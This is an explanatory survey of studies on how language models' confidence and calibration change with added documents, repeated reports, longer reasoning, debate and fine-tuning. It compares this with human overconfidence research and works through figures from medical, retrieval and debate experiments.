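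Nobody can tell in advance which games will be upsets, so the benefit in the six predictable games overstates how much the facts helped. Someone who always picked the team with the better record would have got six out of ten games right. Participants got 5.65 right on average but were 71% confident, so they were overconfident by 14 percentage points.

In both studies that let people choose how much information to gather, those who gathered more tended to score higher on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. When Haran and colleagues fixed the number of looks, high scorers were no more accurate than anyone else, so their advantage seems to have come from looking for longer. They were also less overconfident in the six predictable football games, because they were right more often rather than because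 they were less sure.

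## Do language models become surer when given more to read?

In the football study by Haran and colleagues, extra facts helped people predict games that the stronger team won but misled them about upsets. Extra text can also help or mislead language models. Many chatbots search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the model's input. The added text may contain new evidence, but it may also be irrelevant, false or a repeat of something already in the input.

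Most experiments on this question used models that newer ones have replaced, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The main exception is a late-2026 study of repeated reports, which tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Describing a patient in stages

In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) showed 583 medical cases to two older models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, revealing each in six stages, from a single sentence or exchange to the complete case. On all three sets of cases, both models' accuracy rose almost in a straight line as they received more information.

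Their stated confidence rose too. Across the six stages, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.98 to 0.99 for GPT-4.1 and 0.87 to 0.97 for Llama-3.1. But as with the clinicians, a high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence. If confidence rose steadily from 90% to 95% while accuracy rose steadily from 20% to 60%, the correlation would be perfect.

Stated confidence was also a poor guide to which diagnoses were right. Ren and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.68, even with the best way of asking for confidence in each test. The models' confidence reflected how much they had read more than whether their diagnosis was right.

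Token-based confidence had a different weakness. In one case, Llama-3.1 wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. It gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but the other four were easy to predict once "Ant" was written. The average token probability was therefore 0.754, even though the model had been unsure of the diagnosis.

A second medical study reports confidence levels as well as accuracy. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had six models question and examine simulated patients, give a provisional diagnosis, order tests and then give a final diagnosis. Accuracy in this table means that the model's first choice exactly matched a correct diagnosis:

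| Model | Accuracy before tests | Confidence before tests | Accuracy after tests | Confidence after tests | Change in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 45% | 35% | 77% | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 33% | 23% | 59% | +15 points |
| o4-mini | 15% | 38% | 32% | 78% | +23 points |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 8% | 49% | 23% | 70% | +6 points |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10% | 30% | 16% | 36% | 0 points |
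| Qwen 3 | 10% | 29% | 21% | 47% | +7 points |

The test results made all six models more accurate, roughly doubling accuracy for most of them. But in five of the six, confidence rose even more than accuracy, so a doctor who trusted a model's final confidence would be misled more than one who trusted its provisional confidence.

The size of the gap depends on how the diagnoses are graded. If a model counts as right when any of its top five diagnoses matches exactly, the gaps are smaller, but they still widen for the same five models as they read more. Chiu and colleagues also used a score that adds confidence in closely related diagnoses and subtracts confidence in unrelated ones. That score improved for all six models, so some of their apparent overconfidence came from near misses.

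The models also gathered too little information. They were right 47% to 69% of the time when given the complete case at the start, far more often than when they had to investigate it themselves.

A program can use a model's confidence to decide when to stop asking questions, and Ren and colleagues tested this in simulated consultations. When the program relied on average token probability, it stopped after about 5 turns, and the diagnosis was right 24% of the time. When it relied on stated confidence, it continued for 25 turns and accuracy was 36%. Their own method reached the same accuracy in 18 turns. It lists the symptoms that the suspected disease should cause, then marks each one as present, contradicted or not yet mentioned. Like asking people for reasons against their answer, this draws attention to what is missing.

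### Documents that don't contain the answer

A search often returns documents that match the question's wording but don't answer it. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of helpful and unhelpful documents that small models received with simple factual questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with about 7 billion parameters:

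| Documents | Questions refused | Right when it answered | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 41% | 0.245 |
| Ten unhelpful | 36% | 17% | 0.325 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 0% | 86% | 0.079 |

Ten unhelpful documents made the model more cautious in that it refused many more questions. But it refused over a third of the questions it could have answered without documents, and the answers it did give were often wrong.

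The researchers measured confidence mainly by how closely 16 answers to each question agreed. With only unhelpful documents, the models became strongly overconfident. Their confidence became more spread out rather than rising uniformly, so the fall in accuracy probably caused much of the overconfidence. When one document was helpful, however, accuracy rose so much that the models were underconfident on most types of question. Fischhoff and Slovic's handwriting students also improved more than they realised.

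Having one helpful document mattered more than the total number of documents. When a set already had one helpful document, adding ten more unhelpful ones barely changed the Brier scores based on agreement. Replacing four of the unhelpful documents with helpful ones improved the score on English questions from 0.026 to 0.010, but worsened it on Chinese questions from 0.078 to 0.150.

Stated confidence did not always follow the same pattern. When the researchers asked the models for a single answer with a probability, the Brier score on English questions improved from 0.445 without documents to 0.139 with ten unhelpful documents. This comparison left out questions the models refused to answer, so the improvement may be partly due to their skipping hard questions.

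One remedy is to measure the model's uncertainty with and without the documents, and let it rely on its own knowledge when the documents seem unhelpful. In a test with only unhelpful documents, this method reduced wrongful refusals to 28%, from 77% with a simple cut-off on confidence. The share of questions the model either answered correctly or rightly refused rose from 44% to 52%.

### Shakespeare before a maths problem

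The unhelpful documents in that study resembled the question, so they could suggest wrong answers. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) used text that could not plausibly do so, placing long passages from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science problems. All five models tested on olympiad-level mathematics became less accurate, by between 2.5 and 10 percentage points, and reasoned for less time. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, used 43% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

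To test how the passages affected confidence, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that another model, Qwen3-32B, had written about easier mathematics problems. They removed the last 64 tokens and asked the model how confident it was in the unfinished solution. Without irrelevant text, it gave the highest possible confidence score to 62.0% of the solutions. This rose to 68.0% with 128 tokens of irrelevant text in front, and to 90.4% with 16,000 tokens.

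This is unusually clear evidence of unjustified confidence, because the problem and the reasoning were identical each time, so the solution could not have improved. However, the experiment counted only top scores, so we can't tell how much the model's average confidence rose.

Higher confidence may also have made the model less likely to check its work. When it continued the same reasoning, it finished within another 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the irrelevant text and in 46% with the longest passage. It also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often. But the passage could instead have affected confidence and checking separately.

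Asking a model to check its work again helps more if someone removes the irrelevant text first. On the olympiad problems, Gemma 4 31B was right 72.7% of the time without the Shakespeare passage and 67.0% of the time with it. Prompting the model to check everything again raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% when the passage was still there, and to 71.8% when the researchers also removed it. Removing the passage made less difference for Qwen3.5-27B.

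In people, irrelevant facts about a student's tennis or pot plants tended to lower confidence. The comparison with language models is loose, because those facts were at least about the person participants had to judge. But both findings suggest that the amount of text is a poor predictor of how it will affect a reader.

### False claims

A false passage can be worse than an irrelevant one because it supplies a wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three fairly small and now outdated models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 1 9B) factual questions with no passage, a correct passage or a false one. Each model answered every question 15 times under each condition.

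The models answered many questions correctly nearly every time when given correct passages, and answered many incorrectly nearly every time when given false ones. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden as the US president when it had no passage. After reading that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named Oliver Trump and gave that answer a higher internal score than it had given Biden.

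The researchers then looked at questions that a model usually answered correctly by itself but incorrectly after reading the false passage. The model's uncertainty, calculated from its scores for possible next tokens, stayed low, so someone who used it to find unreliable answers would miss many of these mistakes. But the calculation averaged uncertainty over only the tokens the model was most certain about, so it could leave out doubt about the key word in an answer.

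It is also debatable whether following the passage was a failure. Users often supply a document because they want an answer based on it, and they may know something the model doesn't. The real failure is that the model didn't tell users that the passage contradicted the answer it would otherwise have given.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials in which a tool, a user or another source suggested an answer to one of twelve models. The models were more likely to adopt a wrong suggestion if it was a mistake they were already inclined to make. For example, the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. If a model is prone to answering 137, a faulty calculator that reports 137 will mislead it more easily than one that reports another wrong number.

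A simplified version of their formula, for two competing answers, is

final odds = (initial odds)ʷ × strength of the new evidence

For an ideal reasoner, w is 1. In the arithmetic tests it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their original view. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of 127 over 137, and the calculator's report favours 137 by a factor of 4. The odds should fall to 9/4, leaving the model 69% confident in 127. If w is 0.4, they fall to 9^0.4 / 4, or about 0.6, and the model becomes 62% confident in 137, the wrong answer.

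The same source can help a weak model and harm a strong one. If a model always adopts the answers of a tool that is right 70% of the time, its accuracy becomes 70%. That is a gain for a model that would have been right 50% of the time on its own, and a loss for one that would have been right 90% of the time.

A model that can spot a mistake may still adopt it. On one set of logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models rejected a wrong suggested answer when asked to check it, but adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

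### Two sources with three reports each

Repeated evidence is hard to study because researchers rarely know how much an extra report should change someone's mind. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing cases where the right probability can be calculated exactly.

In each case, the model estimates the probability that the answer to a question is "yes". The prompt gives a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two independent sources then issue three reports each. A source first forms a view, which may be wrong, and each of its reports may then misstate that view. Each report is right 65% of the time, but the correlation between reports from one source varies from 0 (their errors are independent) to 1 (they always agree).

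When the correlation is 0.3, for example, a source's view is right 74.9% of the time, and each report misstates it 19.9% of the time. Suppose all three of a source's reports say "yes". The probability of this happening is

- 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387 if the answer is yes
- 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135 if the answer is no

The three reports therefore multiply the odds of "yes" by 0.387/0.135, or about 2.87. If both sources report "yes" three times, the odds rise by 2.87², or about 8.2. Starting from 50%, the right probability is 89.2%. The next table gives the right probability for the same six reports at each correlation, along with the results of two simple rules:

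| Correlation within a source | Right probability | Counting all six reports | Counting each source once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 89.2% | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 97.6% | 77.5% |

Someone who counts every report will be 20 points too confident if each source is merely repeating itself, while counting each source only once will leave them 20 points underconfident if the reports are independent. Both rules give the wrong confidence when a source's reports are only partly independent.

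Shao and colleagues tested four commercial models on 2,976 of these cases. Without special instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a probability within 0.001 of the right one in 2,974 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975. These two models did not double-count when they had the information they needed.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreement within a source at every level of correlation. When the reports were no more informative than copies, it treated three of them as worth about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. In the example above, that would raise its confidence to about 97% instead of 77.5%. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, made the same kind of mistake, with weights of 3.4 and 5.5.

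GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem. In 1,578 of its 2,972 valid answers, it repeated the starting probability instead of adjusting it in light of the reports.

Size may not be the only reason for these differences. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, whereas Shao and colleagues had turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna. The study didn't test any model both with and without reasoning.

### Why did "count each source once" make some models worse?

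The researchers then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and ignore the others. They measured the average squared distance between each model's probability and the right one, which is the amount that the model's own mistakes add to its expected Brier score. The table shows how the instruction changed this error:

| Model | Change when reports were independent | Change when reports were copies |
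|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.044 (worse) | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.044 (worse) | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.030 (worse) | −0.030 (better) |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.014 (better) | −0.003 (no clear change) |

The instruction made Opus's and Sol's answers worse because they followed it exactly in all 2,976 cases. Their answers were already almost perfect, and the instruction told them to discard four of the six reports. This removed useful evidence when the reports were independent, but not when they were copies.

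Haiku also followed the instruction closely. It had been double-counting, and the rule corrected this when the reports were copies or strongly correlated. When they were independent or only weakly correlated, the rule made Haiku discard more evidence than it had been overcounting.

Luna benefited even though it hardly followed the instruction. When the reports were independent, its answer matched the rule's in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability. The instruction seems to have helped by making Luna use the reports to some extent. Checking whether a model follows an instruction can therefore mislead us about whether the instruction improves its answers.

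Part of the harm came from choosing a rule that keeps each source's earliest report even if its other two reports contradict it. Shao and colleagues calculated that taking a majority vote within each source would reduce the error from 0.045 to 0.019 when reports are independent. A gentler instruction, that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four models. But it helped less than the strict rule in the cases where that rule worked best.

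In real searches, nobody tells the model how reliable its sources are or how closely their errors are related. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers replaced the exact correlation figures with a verbal description. Opus then came within 0.001 of the original answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, while both had done so in all 998 with the exact figures. Some of this drop was inevitable because the models no longer had the figures needed to calculate that answer. The near-perfect scores are evidence that strong models can combine related reports correctly, but they don't show that the models can estimate how closely the reports are related.

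### When repetition looks like agreement

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested repetition with real web pages and contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each of four older models first answered without documents, then received up to ten documents that supported the opposite answer. These were either different documents or rewordings of a single one.

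| Model | Changed its answer after different documents | Changed its answer after rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With one or two documents, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer more often when given different documents than when given rewordings of the same one. As the number of documents grew, rewordings became more effective at changing its answer. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate statements as truer after hearing them repeatedly. The models may have treated repetition as agreement between sources.

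Another possible explanation is that the rewordings were clearer than the sets of different documents. Three-quarters of the documents in the collection contained weak evidence, and some were barely relevant. A set of different documents would often include some of these, while rewordings of a clear document would all be clear. The rewordings may also have been easier to follow than the original web pages because language models wrote them.

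When Llama-3.1-70B already had one document supporting each answer, further rewordings influenced it less, while different documents kept more of their influence. In smaller models, rewordings sometimes still had more influence than different documents.

Naphade measured changes in answers rather than accuracy because the questions were contested. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues measured accuracy in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026). They used 1,900 questions about fictional events, so that the models had to rely on the documents. They gave four older models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, one to five documents. Each original document contained enough to answer the question.

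Repeating a document, whether copied or reworded, made little difference to accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B was right 72.6% of the time with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it and 71.6% with five rewordings. With five different documents, it was right 87.8% of the time. Across the four models, five different documents raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points, while repeats never raised it by more than 4 points.

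The different documents also repeated the answer, but in different forms, such as a news story, a blog post or an encyclopedia entry. With a single document, the models were right 80% of the time when it was an encyclopedia entry and 53% when it was a social media post. If one document was confusing, a different one might make the answer clear, but five copies of the same one would be just as confusing. Different documents also helped Llama-3.1-8B when none of them contained the exact wording of the answer.

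The two studies are compatible, because repetition may lead a model to change its answer to a contested question without helping it find a fact in a document. Neither study measured whether repetition made the models overconfident. Ren and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they added rewordings of one or two exchanges to their medical conversations. Llama-3.1's stated confidence in a given case varied by 48% of its average across versions of the conversation, compared with 15% for average token probability. The rewordings contained no new information, so confidence should not have changed, but the published figures don't show whether it usually rose or fell.

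## Do language models become surer by reasoning or debating longer?

A chatbot that reasons for longer before answering adds only text of its own, not new evidence of the kind a web search might find. That text can still be useful. For example, someone asked whether 391 is a prime number may guess that it is, then find after a minute of arithmetic that it equals 17 × 23. She is rightly surer of her new answer, because she has made better use of what she already knew.

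If reasoning doesn't improve a model's answers, any added confidence in them is unjustified and may lead the model to answer questions it should decline. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues artificially strengthened the internal signs of confidence in Gemma 3 27B, the model declined fewer questions (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026).

Reasoning can rightly make a model surer of the answer it ends up choosing, but it shouldn't, on average, make the model surer of an answer picked out beforehand. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance, and working through the problem will settle which is right. If those probabilities are calibrated, the model will end up with A six times in ten and B four times in ten. Its confidence in the answer it chooses rises from 60% to 100%, and so does its accuracy. But its confidence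 in A rises to 100% in six cases and falls to zero in four, so on average it stays at 60%. If a reasoner can predict that more thought will raise its confidence in A, that confidence should already be higher.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this rule into a test. They compared models' beliefs at the start and end of their reasoning about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers, and fitted a line:

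change in belief = slope × initial belief + constant

For an ideal reasoner, the slope is zero. If the slope is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, a belief of 80% tends to become 83% and a belief of 20% tends to become 17%, so the model drifts further towards what it already thought. He and colleagues found this drift in many models, including GPT-4o, both when a model reasoned alone and when it debated a copy of itself. A positive slope could also mean that the initial beliefs were too cautious, but on forecasting questions more drift was associated with worse Brier scores. Another model estimated the beliefs from the text, so part of the drift may occur only because reasoning sounds more decided by its end.

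### Predicting how sure the experts were

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied how many tokens Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning. They used 300 sentences from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Each sentence ends with a label showing how confident scientists are in it (low, medium, high or very high). They hid the label and asked the model to predict it.

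Accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning and peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens. It fell to 35.7% with 768 tokens and was back at 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. On average, the predicted labels exceeded the scientists' labels by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens.

The researchers repeated the test with the World Health Organization's ratings of how strongly the evidence links substances and other exposures to cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned, and was 62.2% with the maximum reasoning budget. The excess in the predicted ratings grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

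The early gain on the climate sentences is ten out of 300, which could easily be due to chance. The rise in the predicted labels is larger and appears in both tests.

The results show that reasoning made the model overrate how sure the experts were, perhaps because it mostly produced reasons why a statement was plausible. But the experiment didn't measure the model's confidence in its own answers, so we can't tell whether reasoning made it surer of being right. A model that labels the experts' confidence "very high" may be only 30% sure that the label is right.

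Web search had a far bigger effect than reasoning. It raised the accuracy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on the climate sentences from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models need better evidence more than longer reasoning. However, the IPCC reports are public and print the label in brackets after each sentence. A search that found the original sentence would also have found the answer, and the paper reports no check for this. The model may therefore have improved by looking up the labels rather than by judging the evidence better.

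Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked language models to estimate figures that nobody had published in that form, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. In a small test with four models, search made the estimates worse overall. A model's estimate with search was better than its estimate without search only 39.8% of the time.

### More effort from newer models

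In their main experiment, Hobor and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were new at the start of 2026. The models estimated 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For each statistic, they also gave a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the level of effort. Across all the models, more effort did not consistently make the estimates more accurate or the ranges more reliable. The ranges became slightly wider, so by this measure the models became a little less sure. Peterson and Pitz found that people also gave wider ranges when they had more information.

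The effect of reasoning effort differed between models. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value with low effort to 39% with medium effort and 37% with high effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% throughout. Gemini 3 Pro's error seemed to grow with effort, from 16% to 21%, but with low effort it gave no usable answer to more than a fifth of the questions, probably the harder ones.

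### Considering alternatives

Other experiments give reasoning more credit. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared the stated confidence of six reasoning models with that of ordinary versions of the same underlying models. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. (The published results for two of the six are identical to three decimal places, probably because of a copying error, so the exact count is uncertain.)

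Higher accuracy can't explain the whole difference. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1 had a lower expected calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited what one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had written about trivia questions, then had it answer again:

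| Reasoning the model received | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

The edits hardly affected accuracy, so they mainly changed confidence. When only the steps supporting the final answer remained, the calibration error was about as large as with no reasoning. Koriat and colleagues found much the same in people, whose calibration hardly changed when they wrote a reason for their answer but improved when they wrote a reason against it.

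Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its confidence also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The model then gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were usually right.

Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, but ordinary models did not. When the researchers forced a model to continue by adding "Wait" where it had finished, its calibration did not reliably improve.

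Models that express doubt more often don't necessarily give better answers either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. Training models to think for longer made them correct themselves and voice uncertainty more often. But the uncertainty they voiced was often either unrelated to whether the answer was right or associated with wrong answers, in which case it could at least serve as a warning.

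In mathematics, longer reasoning can improve the answers. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, gave two models between 500 and 8,000 tokens to solve each of 30 competition problems. Accuracy rose with the token budget. One model, DeepSeek's R1-32B, also showed higher token-based confidence in its correct answers as the budget grew.

Among high-confidence answers, however, accuracy sometimes fell as the reasoning budget grew. This may only mean that the model had become confident about more problems, not that it had become overconfident. Suppose that after a little reasoning it is highly confident in three answers, all of them right, and after a lot of reasoning it is highly confident in ten, nine of them right. Accuracy among these answers falls from 100% to 90%, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, their total score rises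 from 3 to 8.

### Phrases that go with high confidence

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases that predict a model's confidence. They collected the reasoning of seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions and measured the probability that each model then gave to its chosen option. The length of the reasoning had no consistent relation to confidence. In several models, confidence tended to be higher when the reasoning contained "final answer" and lower when it contained "mistake" or "perhaps". Most such phrases were poor predictors of whether the answer was right.

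A phrase may be only a symptom, since a model that has failed to solve a problem is more likely to write "really stuck". Ozaki and colleagues therefore told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and in a separate test told it to use them. The table shows the expected calibration error:

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the phrases | Told to use the phrases |
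|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 |

Avoiding the phrases reduced the error in six of the seven models, which Ozaki and colleagues take as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. But telling the models to use the phrases also reduced the error in five of them, and it should have increased the error if the phrases cause overconfidence.

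Phi-4 mini's results are especially hard to reconcile with their conclusion. When the model had to use the phrases, its accuracy fell from 66% to 24.5%, about what guessing would achieve. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the model's average confidence was low, at most 38%, even though the phrases supposedly raise confidence.

The instruction to avoid the phrases also mentioned overconfidence, which may have had its own effect. When the researchers left out that mention, Nemotron's error fell to 0.404 instead of 0.334, and Phi-4 mini's to 0.196 instead of 0.128.

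In a further test, the researchers gave no such instruction but made the phrases less probable while the model was writing. This reduced the calibration error in several models with little loss of accuracy, though banning the phrases completely sometimes made the answers much worse. Wording probably influences confidence somewhat, but the main comparison is poor evidence for it.

### Which tasks reward longer reasoning?

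More reasoning can show that an answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, because the solver can check a step, find a mistake and start again. But a model that lacks the relevant facts can't work out how many Germans are extremely conscientious, or which label a panel of scientists chose, however long it reasons. It can produce plausible considerations, but these may all support the same answer.

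Trivia questions fall in between. Reasoning won't supply a name the model never learned, but it can bring up an alternative to the model's first answer. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model's answer is the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. Its confidence falls when its reasoning brings up Pericles and rises again once it has ruled him out. The answer stays the same, but the model has tested it against an alternative. An estimate of a percentage rarely has one obvious alternative to test.

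The studies also made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Hobor and colleagues compared low effort with high effort. Perhaps further reasoning adds little benefit after the first few checks. A better test would give the same model mathematics, trivia and estimation questions, each with several reasoning budgets, and record its stated confidence every time.

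Such a test should distinguish confidence before reasoning from confidence after it. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence beforehand concerns whether the model can solve the problem, while confidence afterwards concerns whether a particular answer is right. A model that has just found and checked a solution should be surer than it was at the start.

### When both debaters expect to win

In a debate, a model also has to face an opponent's objections, which ought to make an overconfident model less sure. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this in 60 policy debates among ten models, all since replaced by newer ones. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one privately estimated its chance of winning. In further debates, models faced copies of themselves, and in some of these the researchers told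 them their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, with even odds stated | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100% and average 50%, however unequal the debaters are. By the end of the debates between different models, the models' average estimate of their own chances was 33 percentage points too high. In 61.7% of those debates, both sides put their chances above 75%. This is overconfidence no matter who won, so the finding doesn't depend on the AI judges, which often disagreed with each other and even with themselves.

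The timing of the questions may explain part of the rise. Each model stated its chances just after writing a speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round, so its latest arguments were still unanswered, though a sensible debater would allow for this. When the researchers asked models to consider how each side could win, the models' confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

Expecting to win a debate is also different from being confident in a fact. A lawyer who speaks well may expect to win a case that she privately thinks is weak. The researchers assigned each model a side, so a model could expect to win without becoming surer that its side was correct. Sounding confident may even be part of arguing for an assigned side. The experiment therefore shows that these models overrated their chances of winning and that arguing made this worse, but it doesn't show that arguing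 made them surer of false claims.

### When debate improves the answer

Questions with known answers allow a more direct test. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2026) had Qwen3-32B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size debate 10,112 questions about cause and effect. One model answered and the other checked the answer. If they disagreed, the first model could change its answer or defend it, and the second model replied once more to any defense. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%.

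Confidence also rose, and the better answers justified at least some of the increase. But before debating, the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Models often became more confident after changing their answers, and did not become less confident when they kept them. Both models were also more likely to concede to a more confident opponent, which is risky when confidence is such a poor guide to who is right. Vamosi had told the first speaker to be confident, so the high initial confidence is not surprising.

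Two different models can correct each other more than copies of one model can, because they make partly different mistakes. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that if debaters treat each other's answers as votes, their average belief in the right answer is not expected to change from round to round.

If eleven models each have an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority vote among them will be right 75% of the time. If, instead of voting, each model repeatedly adopts the answer of another model chosen at random, they will eventually all agree, but their shared answer will be right only 60% of the time. Anyone who judged their confidence by how much they agreed would think they were certain.

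Debate can improve accuracy when right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the average belief in the right answer tends to rise if debaters are more confident when they are right and give more weight to confident answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes another theory, in which accuracy improves if at least one response is close enough to the truth for the others to build on.

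How much debate improves accuracy depends on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate among copies of Qwen3-4B kept improving on a majority vote from round to round, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained little. In Vamosi's experiment, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it spoiled right ones. The corrected answers included 577 in which the first speaker had been more than 90% confident.

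## What do fine-tuning on examples and on human preferences do to confidence?

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas reasoning and debate only give it more text to work from. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Many then train it on people's preferences between answers. Both kinds of training can raise confidence more than accuracy, for different reasons.

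### Why training continues after the answers are right

Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model according to the probability, p, that it gives to the example answer:

loss = −log p

On a question with two options, the model chooses the example answer once that answer's probability passes 50%. But the loss keeps falling as the probability rises, from 0.69 at 50% to 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so training keeps raising the probability of answers the model already gets right.

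The model calculates these probabilities from internal scores, one for each option. With two options, its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the gap between the two scores. Once the model gets every training question right, widening all the gaps lowers the loss without changing a single answer. The gaps also tend to widen on new questions, including those the model gets wrong. Suppose it gets 75% of new questions right and, for simplicity, has the same gap on every question:

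| Gap between scores | Confidence | Loss on training questions (100% right) | Loss on new questions (75% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.02 |

This loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, and it keeps the model calibrated on the training questions, since near-certainty is justified when every answer is right. The model is overconfident only on new questions, which don't affect the training.

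Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) described this pattern in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a large network to sort small photographs into 100 categories, using hundreds of complete passes through the training data. Late in training, its error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss rose because its probabilities were getting worse. It ended with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127, compared with 0.049 for a much smaller, older design.

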